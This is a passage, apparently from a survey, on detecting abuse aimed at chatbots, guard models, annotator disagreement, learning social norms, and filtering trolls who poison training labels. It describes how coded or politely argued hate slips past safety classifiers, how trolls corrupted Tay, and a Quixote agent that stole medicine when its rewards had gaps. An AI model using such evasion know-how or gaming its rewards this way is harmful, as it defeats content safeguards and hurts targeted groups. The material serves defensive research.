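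A classifier has to read the preceding turns to catch such replies. The researchers joined the earlier turns to the new message and marked which part was which, so that BERT could judge the message as a reply. This raised the F1 score from 59 to 66. Without the marking, the earlier turns helped about half as much. The word-averaging classifier got worse when given the earlier turns, probably because it mixed the reply with everything said before.

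### Abuse of real chatbots

Dinan and colleagues studied abuse that people wrote on request, whereas Cercas Curry and colleagues studied messages to three chatbots already in public use. Alana was a talking social bot in an Amazon competition, CarbonBot tried to persuade people on Facebook Messenger to offset the emissions from their flights, and the third was a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist.

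Eight students of gender studies rated 6,837 messages on a scale from friendly to strongly abusive, with at least three students rating each message. They could see the bot's previous turn and one earlier exchange. About 20% of the ratings were abusive, but the researchers had chosen conversations from Alana and ELIZA that contained words on a list, so this figure doesn't measure how common abuse was. The students rated all of CarbonBot's messages, and under 7% of those ratings were abusive.

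The bot itself was the target of 92% of the abuse. About 40% of the abusive messages were sexual harassment, 19% were sexist and 12% insulted the bot's intelligence. Racist abuse made up less than 5%, but most of it was aimed at other people. A detector could therefore score well on this collection while missing most of the racism, which is what a chatbot most needs to avoid learning.

Abuse of chatbots differs enough from abuse on social media to affect training. On chatbot messages, a BERT classifier trained on tweets scored 38, while one trained on chatbot messages scored 89. Training on Wikipedia comments gave a score of 84 with about as many examples as the chatbot training set, and 88 with about 40 times as many.

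Giving BERT the preceding turns made no useful difference here. It scored 88.9 without them, 89.0 with the bot's last turn and 88.2 with two more turns. This need not contradict Dinan and colleagues, who had asked people to write replies that were offensive only in the context of the conversation. Most real abusers were blunt, and the students rated only 16% of the abuse as implicit. An average over mostly blunt insults can hide a detector's failure on the few messages whose meaning depends on earlier turns, and organised trolls would have good reason to send such messages.

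### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. *SalamahBench* (2026) explains that a guard model can check the user's message before the chatbot receives it, and can check the reply either as a whole or token by token while the chatbot writes it.

Google's ShieldGemma is a text generator used as a classifier. Its prompt contains the policy, the message and a question about whether the message violates the policy. The software then calculates a score by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses a list of 14 hazards, including hate, and outputs the category of the hazard it detects.

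Developers can also write the policy themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two guard models that read a developer's policy each time they judge a message, and reason about it before they answer. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the text without collecting new labels. On OpenAI's own test with several policies at once, the larger model was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI conceded that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

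Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models either brief definitions of Bluesky's categories or the full rules with their exceptions. The full rules roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. With the full rules, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the unsafe posts in the random sample, and 55% of its flags were right.

The specialised guard models did much worse on the same posts. Under its own policy, Llama Guard 4 caught 42% of the unsafe posts, and 91% of its flags were wrong. It also flagged 15% of a separate set of harmless posts from organisations such as news outlets and government bodies. It did better with Bluesky's policy, but still worse than the general-purpose model Meta had made it from. Shieldstral, a 2026 guard model designed to follow any policy it is given, caught 96% of the unsafe posts but flagged a third of all the random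 posts.

These figures rest on fewer than 30 unsafe posts, many of the posts included images, and the guard models were designed for conversations with AI systems, so the figures are weak evidence of how the models rank on chat messages. They do show that a guard model's score on one service can be a poor guide to its performance on another.

Developers can also supply past decisions alongside the rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read text instructions but return a probability or a choice directly. Examples of similar past decisions generally made Jev better at separating harmful posts from harmless ones. With Laya, they often only changed how many posts it flagged, which a developer could have done by moving the threshold.

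### Hate without slurs

A person can argue for excluding a group without using an offensive word. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested whether detectors recognise such arguments. They took 4,745 hateful posts and used a language model to identify each post's conclusion, for example that a town should expel a certain group. The model then wrote an argument that leads to the conclusion without stating it. Such an argument might combine the claims that anyone who increases crime harms the community and that the group has increased crime in the town.

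The researchers also made two vaguer versions of each argument. One replaced the group's name with a coded reference, and the other turned the argument into a casual post full of hints and disclaimers. The table gives the percentage of texts that detectors recognised as hateful.

| Detector | Original post | Polite argument | Coded group name | Hints and disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateRoBERTa (trained classifier) | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
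| Llama Guard 3, small version | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma, small version | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Average of all 12 systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

Part of this drop occurred because some texts were unclear examples of hate. When three people checked a sample, a majority found valid hidden hate in 85% of the polite arguments but in only 64% of the posts with hints and disclaimers. The guard models were also small, and the main test contained no harmless texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the trained classifier's fall from 69% to 12% on the polite arguments is far too large for unclear examples alone to explain.

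Su and colleagues think the models can recognise hostility but fail to infer the missing step in a post's argument. When they added that step to the vaguest posts, one small model's detection rate rose from 23% to 92%. But adding it nearly made the hostile claim explicit, which also made the task easier. Detection was worst for politics and social class, where hidden hate most resembles ordinary political debate. A detector sensitive enough to catch it there would probably flag a lot of legitimate argument.

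### Reclaimed slurs, dialect and quotation

Some groups have reclaimed slurs against them and use the words among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 online posts containing one of three slurs, against Black people, gay people and women, and asked members of those groups to judge how each post used the word.

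In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) then compared eight AI systems with the majority judgement. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the slur against Black people, where nearly every score was negative. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

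The comparison is somewhat unfair. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, which a detector usually has no way to tell. WildGuard's makers also built it for requests to chatbots, not for standalone posts. But a service that ran WildGuard on its users' messages would still have flagged all of these.

Explaining reclaimed language in the policy had limited benefit. Exempting such language in ShieldGemma's policy with one added sentence raised the model's F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64. But it also lowered the model's scores for hateful uses, so the change worked much like a higher threshold. Definitions made two of the general-purpose models worse. Chance and Chang could not adjust Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard in this way.

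Dialect causes similar errors in messages with no slurs. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, according to the review in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The classifiers had learned the bias from the labels in their training data. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators called fewer of those tweets offensive. A separate study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets.

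Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used BERT classifier and found that it still gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times higher than standard American English, and an average score for hatred of a group 8.8 times higher. These ratios don't show how many people the software would wrongly flag, since that depends on the threshold. Ghimire argues that whoever sets one threshold for everybody turns the biased scores into discrimination, even though the rule looks neutral.

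*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from the text used to train language models, and that the dialect makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major collections. If developers filter chat logs with a biased detector, a chatbot that learns from its users would similarly learn less from people who write in this dialect, a harm beyond that of unfair refusals.

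Quotation and counter-speech (speech that opposes hate) are hard to distinguish from hate because they often contain the same words. Mazzoni and Failla note that classifiers struggle with counter-speech and rely too much on the names of groups. A classifier learns to treat a group's name as evidence of abuse when the name appears mostly in abusive training examples.

Chance and Chang asked the systems that can write explanations to identify how each post used a slur, choosing from eight answers that included quotation, counter-speech and sarcasm. Adding definitions improved most systems' overall accuracy but lowered it for the slur against women, and one model began giving only three of the eight answers. Even with better instructions, systems evidently still need to understand what the writer is doing.

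### Languages other than English

A chatbot that recognises hate in English may miss the same hate in another language. In March 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions in English and Persian. The ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reports that, across 800 responses, every chatbot did worse in Persian.

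The clearest example was a question that used a derogatory word for Jews to describe American behaviour towards Iran. According to ADL's *Lost in Translation*, a chatbot recognised the word as an antisemitic slur in English, but in Persian it discussed geopolitics and national interests and rarely mentioned antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post (2026) also reports that ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones.

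The test covered only the chatbots' answers, so it can't show whether a separate guard model would have caught the slur. Some of its questions also didn't test whether the chatbots could recognise hate. "Does Iran spread antisemitism?" contains no hateful language, and a vague answer could come from weak Persian sources or from caution about politics. Eight questions about one war are also a narrow sample. The slur is more convincing evidence, because the chatbot failed to recognise it when only the language changed.

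### Why annotators disagree

All these results compare a detector with people's labels, and people often disagree. Cercas Curry and colleagues measured agreement among their students with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.96 for whether a message was racist, 0.69 for whether it was abusive at all, 0.46 for how severe it was and 0.26 for whether the abuse was explicit or implicit. The students had to guess the tone from a transcript, so one might take "wtf" as an insult and another as surprise. They generally assumed the user was a straight white man unless the conversation suggested otherwise.

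Annotators can disagree even when they belong to the group that the abuse targets. In Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs, agreement (measured by alpha) was 0.21 among women, 0.15 among LGBTQIA+ annotators and 0.06 among Black annotators. Interviews suggested that people's personal histories with the words explained part of the disagreement. Each group had only a handful of annotators, recruited through networks for people in AI research, so the values could easily differ with other annotators.

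Toxicity labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in attacks on Black people and more in African American English. A classifier trained on their labels would learn both errors, and a test based on the same labels would count those errors as correct.

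When abuse is rare, even a small share of wrong labels can distort a detector's reported performance. In the earlier example of a million messages, annotators might label all 20,000 abusive ones correctly but also label 1% of the harmless ones as abusive. The test data would then contain 29,800 messages labelled abusive. A perfect detector would flag only the 20,000 that really are abusive, so it would appear to miss about a third of the abuse.

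Researchers often avoid this problem by discarding difficult cases. Mazzoni and Failla, for example, removed posts that appeared more than once with contradictory labels. That is reasonable for comparing two models, but it makes the test easier than real use. Cercas Curry and colleagues instead published every student annotator's rating, so others can see where the annotators disagreed.

A guard model's score also depends on what counts as unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba, notes that public tests and guard models differ on this. Qwen3Guard can label a message "controversial", and counting those messages as unsafe makes its results agree better with one of the stricter tests, even though the labels themselves stay the same.

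A shared written policy makes people more consistent, but they still disagree about some posts. Two of the researchers who labelled the Bluesky posts agreed on whether a post was safe with a kappa of 0.81. But when two AI models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, two researchers agreed on which model had made the better decision only 40% of the time.

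## Teaching a chatbot social norms from human behaviour

A detector can flag an abusive message, but the chatbot still needs a suitable reply. After Tay, several researchers argued that a bot needs a model of how people behave as well as a list of banned words. Mark Riedl, who studies AI at Georgia Tech, said in Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that Tay clearly didn't understand what it was saying and that the problem "goes way beyond having a dictionary of bad words".

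A norm model predicts what people in a community would find acceptable to say or do. Researchers have tried training such models on stories, social media replies and the opinions of paid workers. None of these sources shows exactly how a decent person would answer a hateful message, so it matters which one a model learned from.

### Rewards from stories

Riedl and his colleague Brent Harrison already had a system for this, Quixote, which Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) announced a month before Tay's launch. Riedl thinks stories tend to show a culture at its best, because protagonists mostly behave well and villains usually come to a bad end. A program rewarded for acting like a protagonist should therefore learn ordinary manners.

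Quixote uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions many times and learns to prefer those that earn the most reward. In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl explain how to derive the rewards from stories. Software groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that fit no group. It then arranges the events in a tree, where each path from the root is one acceptable way for the story to go. The agent earns a reward each time it carries out the next event on a path, and events that appear in more stories earn more.

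The researchers tested Quixote on a simulated errand. The agent had to bring medicine home from a pharmacy, preferably a strong medicine that required a prescription as well as money. It could buy the medicine or steal it. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every action, and stealing takes one action while buying takes two, asking and paying. An agent rewarded only for getting home with the medicine will steal it, because stealing loses fewer points and avoids the trips to the bank and the doctor. If asking and paying each earn 10 points because they are events in the stories, buying earns 20 points while stealing still loses 1, so the agent buys.

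The trained Quixote agent did much the same. It got a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong medicine and went home. If neither the clinic nor the doctor gave it a prescription, it bought the weak medicine. People who watched replays compared it with an agent rewarded only for completing the errand. In 108 comparisons, they found the Quixote agent more humanlike 74 times and less humanlike 20 times.

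But when the researchers deleted paying for the medicine or withdrawing money from the stories, the agent went back to stealing. It also stole when the software that matched story events to actions confused buying medicine with picking it up, unless the reward for buying was large enough to make up for the extra step. Quixote has no rule against theft. It only gives honest behaviour a higher reward, and one gap in the stories can undo that.

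The researchers also wrote all 213 stories themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary fiction would teach the same lesson. Many popular heroes are thieves, and much older fiction treats contempt for foreigners as normal. *Popular Science* suggested that this kind of training could have taught Tay how to talk about race and gender, but the simulated pharmacy did not test conversation, which is far more open-ended than an errand with a short list of possible actions. *Story Shaping* (2023) later used a similar method, rewarding an agent for encountering the places and objects in a story and performing its actions. This visibly changed the agent's behaviour without making it worse at its tasks, but it too concerned an agent's actions rather than how a chatbot should answer a bigot.

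### Knowing when somebody is playing the bot

In MIT Technology Review, Kristian Hammond proposed an approach that is much less demanding for the bot, which would know just enough to notice when a user is trying to trick it. His proposal falls between the obvious fixes for Tay and a bot that fully understands everything people say to it, which he estimated would take twenty years of risky research. The obvious fixes included banning certain terms, not letting Tay learn from a single user, keeping newly learned material out of public tweets, and having a person moderate it. He thought these were good engineering but would only make Tay look smarter.

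Hammond, who has performed improvised comedy for about 20 years, compares the bot to a comedian who asks the audience for a suggestion and hears something obscene. The comedian can politely claim to have heard "mailbox" and carry on. In private chats, Hammond's bot would tell the user that it knew what was going on. In public tweets, it would name whoever had taught it each new "fact". He guessed that the shame would stop even the nastiest attacks.

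Noticing a trick is much more practical with today's language models than it was in 2016. I am less confident that shame would work, since a troll from a message board might treat a public credit as a trophy. The proposal also doesn't cover people who aren't trying to trick the bot, such as a user who sincerely believes that some group is inferior. Lee Luda demeaned lesbians when somebody simply asked for its opinion, so a bot that notices tricks would still need some idea of what is decent to say.

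### Raising a chatbot like a child

In *Modelling a socialised chatbot using trust development in children*, Bridge, Raper and colleagues (2021) at Oxford Brookes University argue that Tay was naive because it gave every tweet equal weight. Psychologists have found that children are more selective and consider how trustworthy and moral a person seems before learning from them. The researchers therefore propose a bot, A1B0T, that learns mostly from role models its developers choose.

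Their example of a role model is BBC News. A1B0T would give the most weight to tweets from the BBC, slightly less to tweets from accounts that the BBC follows, less again to accounts that those accounts follow, and so on. Following the BBC would not increase an account's weight, because anyone can do that. Many newly created troll accounts would have almost no influence, however much they tweeted, unless an account close to the BBC in this chain of follows followed them. This is simpler than a user model, which would also use what each person had written.

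Bridge and colleagues never built or tested A1B0T, and I doubt that the follower network would work as well as they hope. A newsroom follows people because they make news, and some of them do so by saying hateful things. The BBC's tweets would also teach the bot to write headlines, which would be little help in responding to insults. Still, deciding in advance whom a bot may learn from is sensible and would have blocked much of the attack on Tay. The researchers admit that different role models could just as easily produce a bot with unacceptable morals. They also leave open whether experts, the community or somebody else should choose the role models.

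### Learning which questions people answer

In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger experiment with real people. Their agent posted questions under photos on Instagram and used the replies to improve a model that answers questions about images. If a photo showed an animal that the model couldn't identify, the agent might ask whether it was a deer.

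The agent had to ask questions that would teach it something and that people would bother to answer. Its reward therefore had two parts:

R = α × R_interaction + (1 − α) × R_knowledge, where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The interaction reward came from a classifier trained on the agent's own past questions. Questions that had brought in new information were positive examples and the rest were negative, and the classifier scored each possible new question between 0 and 1. The knowledge reward was the image model's uncertainty about the answer, which fell as the model saw more examples of the same thing. The number α set the balance between the two rewards.

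This table uses invented scores to show how α changes the choice of question.

| Question | Interaction reward | Knowledge reward | R if α = 1 | R if α = 0.5 | R if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the shirt? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Is that a deer? | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Are these tools for left-handed people? | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When α is 1, the agent asks about the shirt, a question that people will answer but that the agent learns little from. When α is 0, it asks about the tools and probably gets no answer. With both rewards, it asks about the deer.

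There are far too many possible sentences to try, so the researchers first trained a network to represent realistic questions in a compressed form. The agent chose a point in that compressed space, and another network turned it into words. Every so often, the researchers retrained the image model on the new answers and updated the interaction reward, so the agent's questions kept changing.

Over eight months the agent asked about 236,000 questions. The share that brought informative replies rose from 22% to 33%, fairly close to the 37% for questions that people had edited to make them more appealing. The image model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 18% to 39%.

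Removing either reward made the agent much less useful. With only the knowledge reward, it asked longer and harder questions, and its response rate fell to 12.3%. It ended with fewer than half as many replies, although it had asked more questions, and its image model reached only 31.4% accuracy. With only the interaction reward, the agent got the highest response rate, but it kept asking about colours and the time of day, and the answers did not improve the image model. Another version had both rewards but could use any words instead of the compressed space. Its questions became incoherent, and the researchers stopped it when its response rate reached 6%.

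Unlike Tay, the agent started every exchange. Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) points out that users therefore could not coordinate an attack on it. Someone who got a question could still give a silly answer, but trolls could not gather to teach the agent whatever they wanted. Crowdworkers also checked every question before the agent posted it and rejected any that seemed rude or offensive. These were good protections, but an ordinary chatbot can't start every exchange, because its purpose is to answer people who write to it. The human checks also make it hard to know how well the agent would have behaved without them.

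Krishna and colleagues' interaction reward taught their agent which questions people answer. By the end, the agent asked more about materials and colours and less often asked people to count things or explain why somebody was doing something. This is useful, but it taught the agent little about which views are decent, so the claim that the reward guides it towards a community's "prosocial norms" is rather generous. On a forum whose members enjoy mocking immigrants, a question that invited mockery would get plenty of answers, and the same reward would teach the agent to ask more such questions. Krishna told Stanford HAI that a lot of research remained to be done on the biases such systems might learn from people.

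### Rules of thumb

A more direct way to teach a model decency is to show it examples. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains about 58,000 conversations in which one speaker says something problematic and the other responds constructively. In one, a speaker mentions seeing someone overdose and telling nobody. The reply is linked to a short rule of thumb, that you should look out for others, and reminds the speaker of that responsibility. The collection also covers prejudice. For example, a post implying that Asian actors don't belong in Hollywood films is matched with the rule that it is wrong to think so.

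OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the problematic messages because writing them could have distressed people. Crowdworkers then chose or wrote a rule of thumb and wrote a reply based on it. The instructions encouraged them to ask questions before criticising, to show empathy and to suggest something better. Other workers checked the conversations for harsh or accusatory replies. Three workers also labelled each problematic speaker's message as casual, needing caution or needing human intervention, as in an emergency. The labels describe what the bot should do next, so a conversation about race does not need a caution label just because of its subject.

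Kim and colleagues trained two models on this material. Canary reads a conversation and produces a label and, if necessary, a rule. Prost writes the reply, either directly or after generating its own rule. Because Canary is separate, developers can change the rules without retraining the whole chatbot, and people can read the rule behind a reply.

Canary's label was right 77% of the time on new conversations, compared with 73% for a BERT classifier. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49.

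To test the bots on real hostility, the researchers had them respond to toxic Reddit posts and used classifiers to judge the responses. The table gives percentages.

| Bot | Disagreed with the post | Agreed with the post | Response flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11.2 | 18.6 | 41.0 |
| BlenderBot 1 | 14.0 | 24.2 | 19.6 |
| Instruct GPT-3 (trained to follow instructions) | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
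| Prost, response only | 14.8 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Prost, rule first | 38.7 | 4.6 | 19.3 |

When Prost wrote a rule before responding, it disagreed with toxic posts far more often, but the share of its responses flagged as offensive tripled. Kim and colleagues attribute this to responses that rejected a hateful claim by repeating part of it, which the classifier mistook for hate. That explanation fits the general trouble detectors have with counter-speech. But even this version neither agreed nor disagreed with more than half of the posts, and a neutral response to hate can look like agreement.

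Canary's rules also helped other chatbots. When the researchers added the rules to GPT-3's prompt, human judges preferred its replies two to three times as often as those it gave without the rules. With the rules, GPT-3 did about as well overall as Instruct GPT-3, which had been trained much more. These chatbots are old, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to current ones, though I still expect a clear written rule to help.

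Almost all the workers were from the US, and most were white and liberal-leaning. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may not suit other cultures and that the wisdom of the crowd is not the same as moral correctness.

### Whose judgements a norm model copies

Delphi is a model that predicts how people would judge an action from a short description of it. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the US. It predicts that people would judge killing a bear to be wrong, killing one to save a child to be okay, and killing one to please a child to be wrong. On new examples, its answers matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4.

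The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in 2021. Visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, and within days the website had a disclaimer. Delphi's high agreement with crowdworkers on ordinary situations evidently didn't prevent it from giving terrible answers to people who were trying to get them.

The researchers collected visitors' questions that Delphi had got wrong, paid crowdworkers to judge them, and trained an improved version, Delphi+, on the results. The visitors had no say in the answers. A chatbot developer could do the same with hateful messages, which seems a much safer way to learn from trolls than Tay's.

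To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, for example that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, and Delphi+ rejected 0.7%. Delphi did worst on groups defined by wealth or social class, where it rejected about 6%. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, Delphi rejected 0.2% overall. Perhaps it had treated some of the original statements as claims about the world as it is, in which poor people often can't exercise their rights.

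Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, think that training models on people's moral judgements is a mistake, however accurate the models become. Averaging many guesses works well for the weight of an ox, which people can check, but an average of moral opinions can't be checked in this way and favours the majority. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn those prejudices as common sense. Talat and colleagues also point out that slavery was once widely accepted and that such views changed because some people disagreed with them, whereas people who disagree with a model have nobody to argue with.

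Talat and colleagues' other main objection is that Delphi does more than describe opinions. Jiang and colleagues present its answers as predictions of what certain people would say and don't endorse them. But "it's wrong" sounds like a verdict, and a chatbot that acts on the prediction turns it into a rule. I think Talat and colleagues are right, but it is less clear that they have an alternative for chatbots. They compare good safety measures to seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics. However, a chatbot that declines hateful requests has to distinguish them from harmless ones, and that distinction depends on somebody's judgement. The practical question is whether users can find out whose judgement it was and challenge it.

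Matching human judgements may also be a poor test of moral competence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models and found that these evaluations mostly check whether a model agrees with people on carefully selected scenarios. A model could do well on such a test and still fail when someone tries to confuse it.

### Norms in other societies

Delphi's accuracy on the norms of other cultures was uneven. It correctly predicted that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

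Newer general-purpose models are very good at predicting average opinion in the US. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared ratings of everyday behaviour with the group's average, and the models came closer to it than nearly all the individual participants did. This is impressive, but a little less than it sounds, because a person's own rating reflects personal taste as well as knowledge of the norm, while a model trained on text from millions of people is likely to end up near the average.

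The models do much worse at capturing how societies differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four leading models with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The ratings covered 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours, such as laughing, with one of 10 situations. The models severely underestimated the differences between societies. A chatbot that relied on them would tend to assume that everyone has roughly the same manners, and could easily miss an insult that only people in one country would recognise.

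Knowing that something is rude is also different from knowing how to react to it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) had models predict how observers would feel and act when somebody broke a norm. The models predicted more punishment and intervention than people did, and less compassion. People generally preferred restraint. A chatbot that relied on these predictions to choose its replies would probably lecture a user over a single swear word that most people would let pass.

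Both 2026 studies concern everyday behaviour. Disagreements over etiquette are mostly harmless, but disagreements over which groups deserve respect are much more serious. An accurate model of local opinion on that question could make a chatbot worse.

### When the community itself is hateful

Researchers often call systems that take account of such norms "socially aware". Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, use the term for systems that can understand and respond to social signals in language and the surrounding environment. Such a system would consider who is speaking to whom, how they are related, what norms and culture they share and what they want from the conversation. Yang and colleagues argue that language models don't yet qualify because they still struggle to recognise these signals and reason with them.

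They also say that social awareness doesn't require a moral stance. They want developers to consider how their systems affect society, including through bias, but being able to read a community's norms is separate from judging whether those norms are good. A bot that joined a racist forum, worked out what its members liked to hear and said it would show a good deal of social awareness.

The main objection to learning norms from behaviour is that a norm model estimates what a given community will accept, so if the community is hateful, a more accurate model will be more hateful. More data from the same community would make the problem worse.

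One answer is to choose which community the chatbot learns from. Quixote learned from stories about well-behaved people, A1B0T would learn from the BBC, and ProsocialDialog came from workers with careful instructions. This protects against trolls, but it does less about prejudices that the chosen people share, as the example of the Roma shows, and it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses. But a developer who trains on whatever users type has also chosen a source, and usually a worse one.

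Written principles can correct some of the prejudices that remain. Jiang and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that ethics should use principles to correct people's judgements and judgements to correct the principles. They built a version of Delphi that breaks a described action into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each part, and adds verdicts from ten written moral principles, such as a rule against killing. It then looks for the conclusion that best fits all these verdicts. For "mass genocide to achieve a greater good", the greater good counts in favour of the action, but the genocide and the rule against killing count against it.

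People can read written principles and argue about them, which addresses part of Talat and colleagues' complaint. But principles still need interpretation. Jiang and colleagues give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people. Examples of how people handle such cases are still useful, so it makes sense to use them alongside written principles.

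Fixed limits are stricter than penalties because no amount of reward can outweigh them. In the formula that Krishna and colleagues used, a developer could subtract a penalty from R for an offensive question, but the agent would still ask it if the other rewards were high enough. With a fixed limit, the agent picks the question with the highest R from the permitted ones. A limit that made theft impossible in the simulated pharmacy would have stopped the Quixote agent from stealing, whatever was missing from its stories. The crowdworkers on Instagram enforced such a limit, since a question they rejected never appeared, however well it scored.

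I think a chatbot needs some fixed limits on hate. It can reasonably adopt a community's slang and sense of humour, but its willingness to demean people shouldn't depend on how many users would enjoy it. Enforcing those limits is difficult because a person or program has to recognise what falls outside them. The agent on Instagram asked roughly 1,000 questions a day, few enough for people to check. Tay tweeted far faster, and a popular chatbot today is even busier, so automatic detectors do most of the checking, and they still miss a lot of politely worded hate.

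## Telling helpers from trolls

Detectors judge a message mainly by its words, so they often miss politely worded hate. A developer usually also knows who sent the message and what else that person has written. A user model uses that whole record to estimate how far to trust a user's messages and feedback. It aims to distinguish helpers, who give honest input and feedback, from trolls, whose input and feedback are careless or malicious.

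### Why a whole record helps

Suppose users label a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe, and a detector checks each label. The detector disagrees with 10% of helpers' labels, because it makes mistakes, and with 60% of trolls' labels. A developer who judges each user by a single label will wrongly suspect 10% of helpers and miss 40% of trolls. With ten labels per user, the developer can instead suspect users who have at least four disagreements. The developer will then wrongly suspect only about 1% of helpers and catch about 95% of trolls.

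This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but often they aren't. A detector that misreads someone's dialect will probably misread it in every message, so a longer record can make a wrong judgement look more certain.

A record of a user's past comments can also help to judge their next message. *User-Aware Multilingual Abusive Content Detection in Social Media* (2024) gives each user a "polarity", which is the number of harmless past comments minus the number of abusive ones, divided by the total. Someone with 18 harmless comments and 2 abusive ones scores 0.8, and the detector uses that score along with the new comment.

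### The SafetyMix benchmark

Researchers at Meta built the SafetyMix benchmark to compare ways of learning from a mixture of helpers and trolls. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used it to train a classifier on labels from simulated users to sort messages into safe and unsafe.

The messages came from the 30,000 that Dinan and colleagues had collected, half of them ordinary and half written to fool a detector. A tenth were unsafe. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten for each of about 20 simulated users. The researchers kept the sets this small because larger ones would have made the task too easy. They tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving safe and unsafe ones equal weight, so that random guessing would produce an error rate of 50%.

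| User type | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct |
| Troll | Ordinary | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Master troll | Written to fool a detector | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe troll | Both kinds | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Both kinds | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Written to fool a detector, all unsafe | Always "safe" |

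Each experiment mixed one type of troll with helpers, half and half. The main methods for dealing with the trolls all began with cross-validation. The software split the training data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. It repeated this until every message had a prediction, and treated any label that differed from the prediction as suspicious.

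Per-example removal drops every message with a suspicious label, whoever sent it. Per-user removal drops all of a user's messages if the share with suspicious labels exceeds a threshold. The combined method first drops all messages from the worst users, then the suspicious messages from everyone else.

Soft scoring also decides message by message, but it takes the sender's record into account:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the user's other examples)

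f = yp + (1 − y)(1 − p)

Here y is the user's label (0 for safe, 1 for unsafe) and p is the model's probability that the message is unsafe, so f is the probability the model gives to the user's label. The function g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α sets how much the message itself counts.

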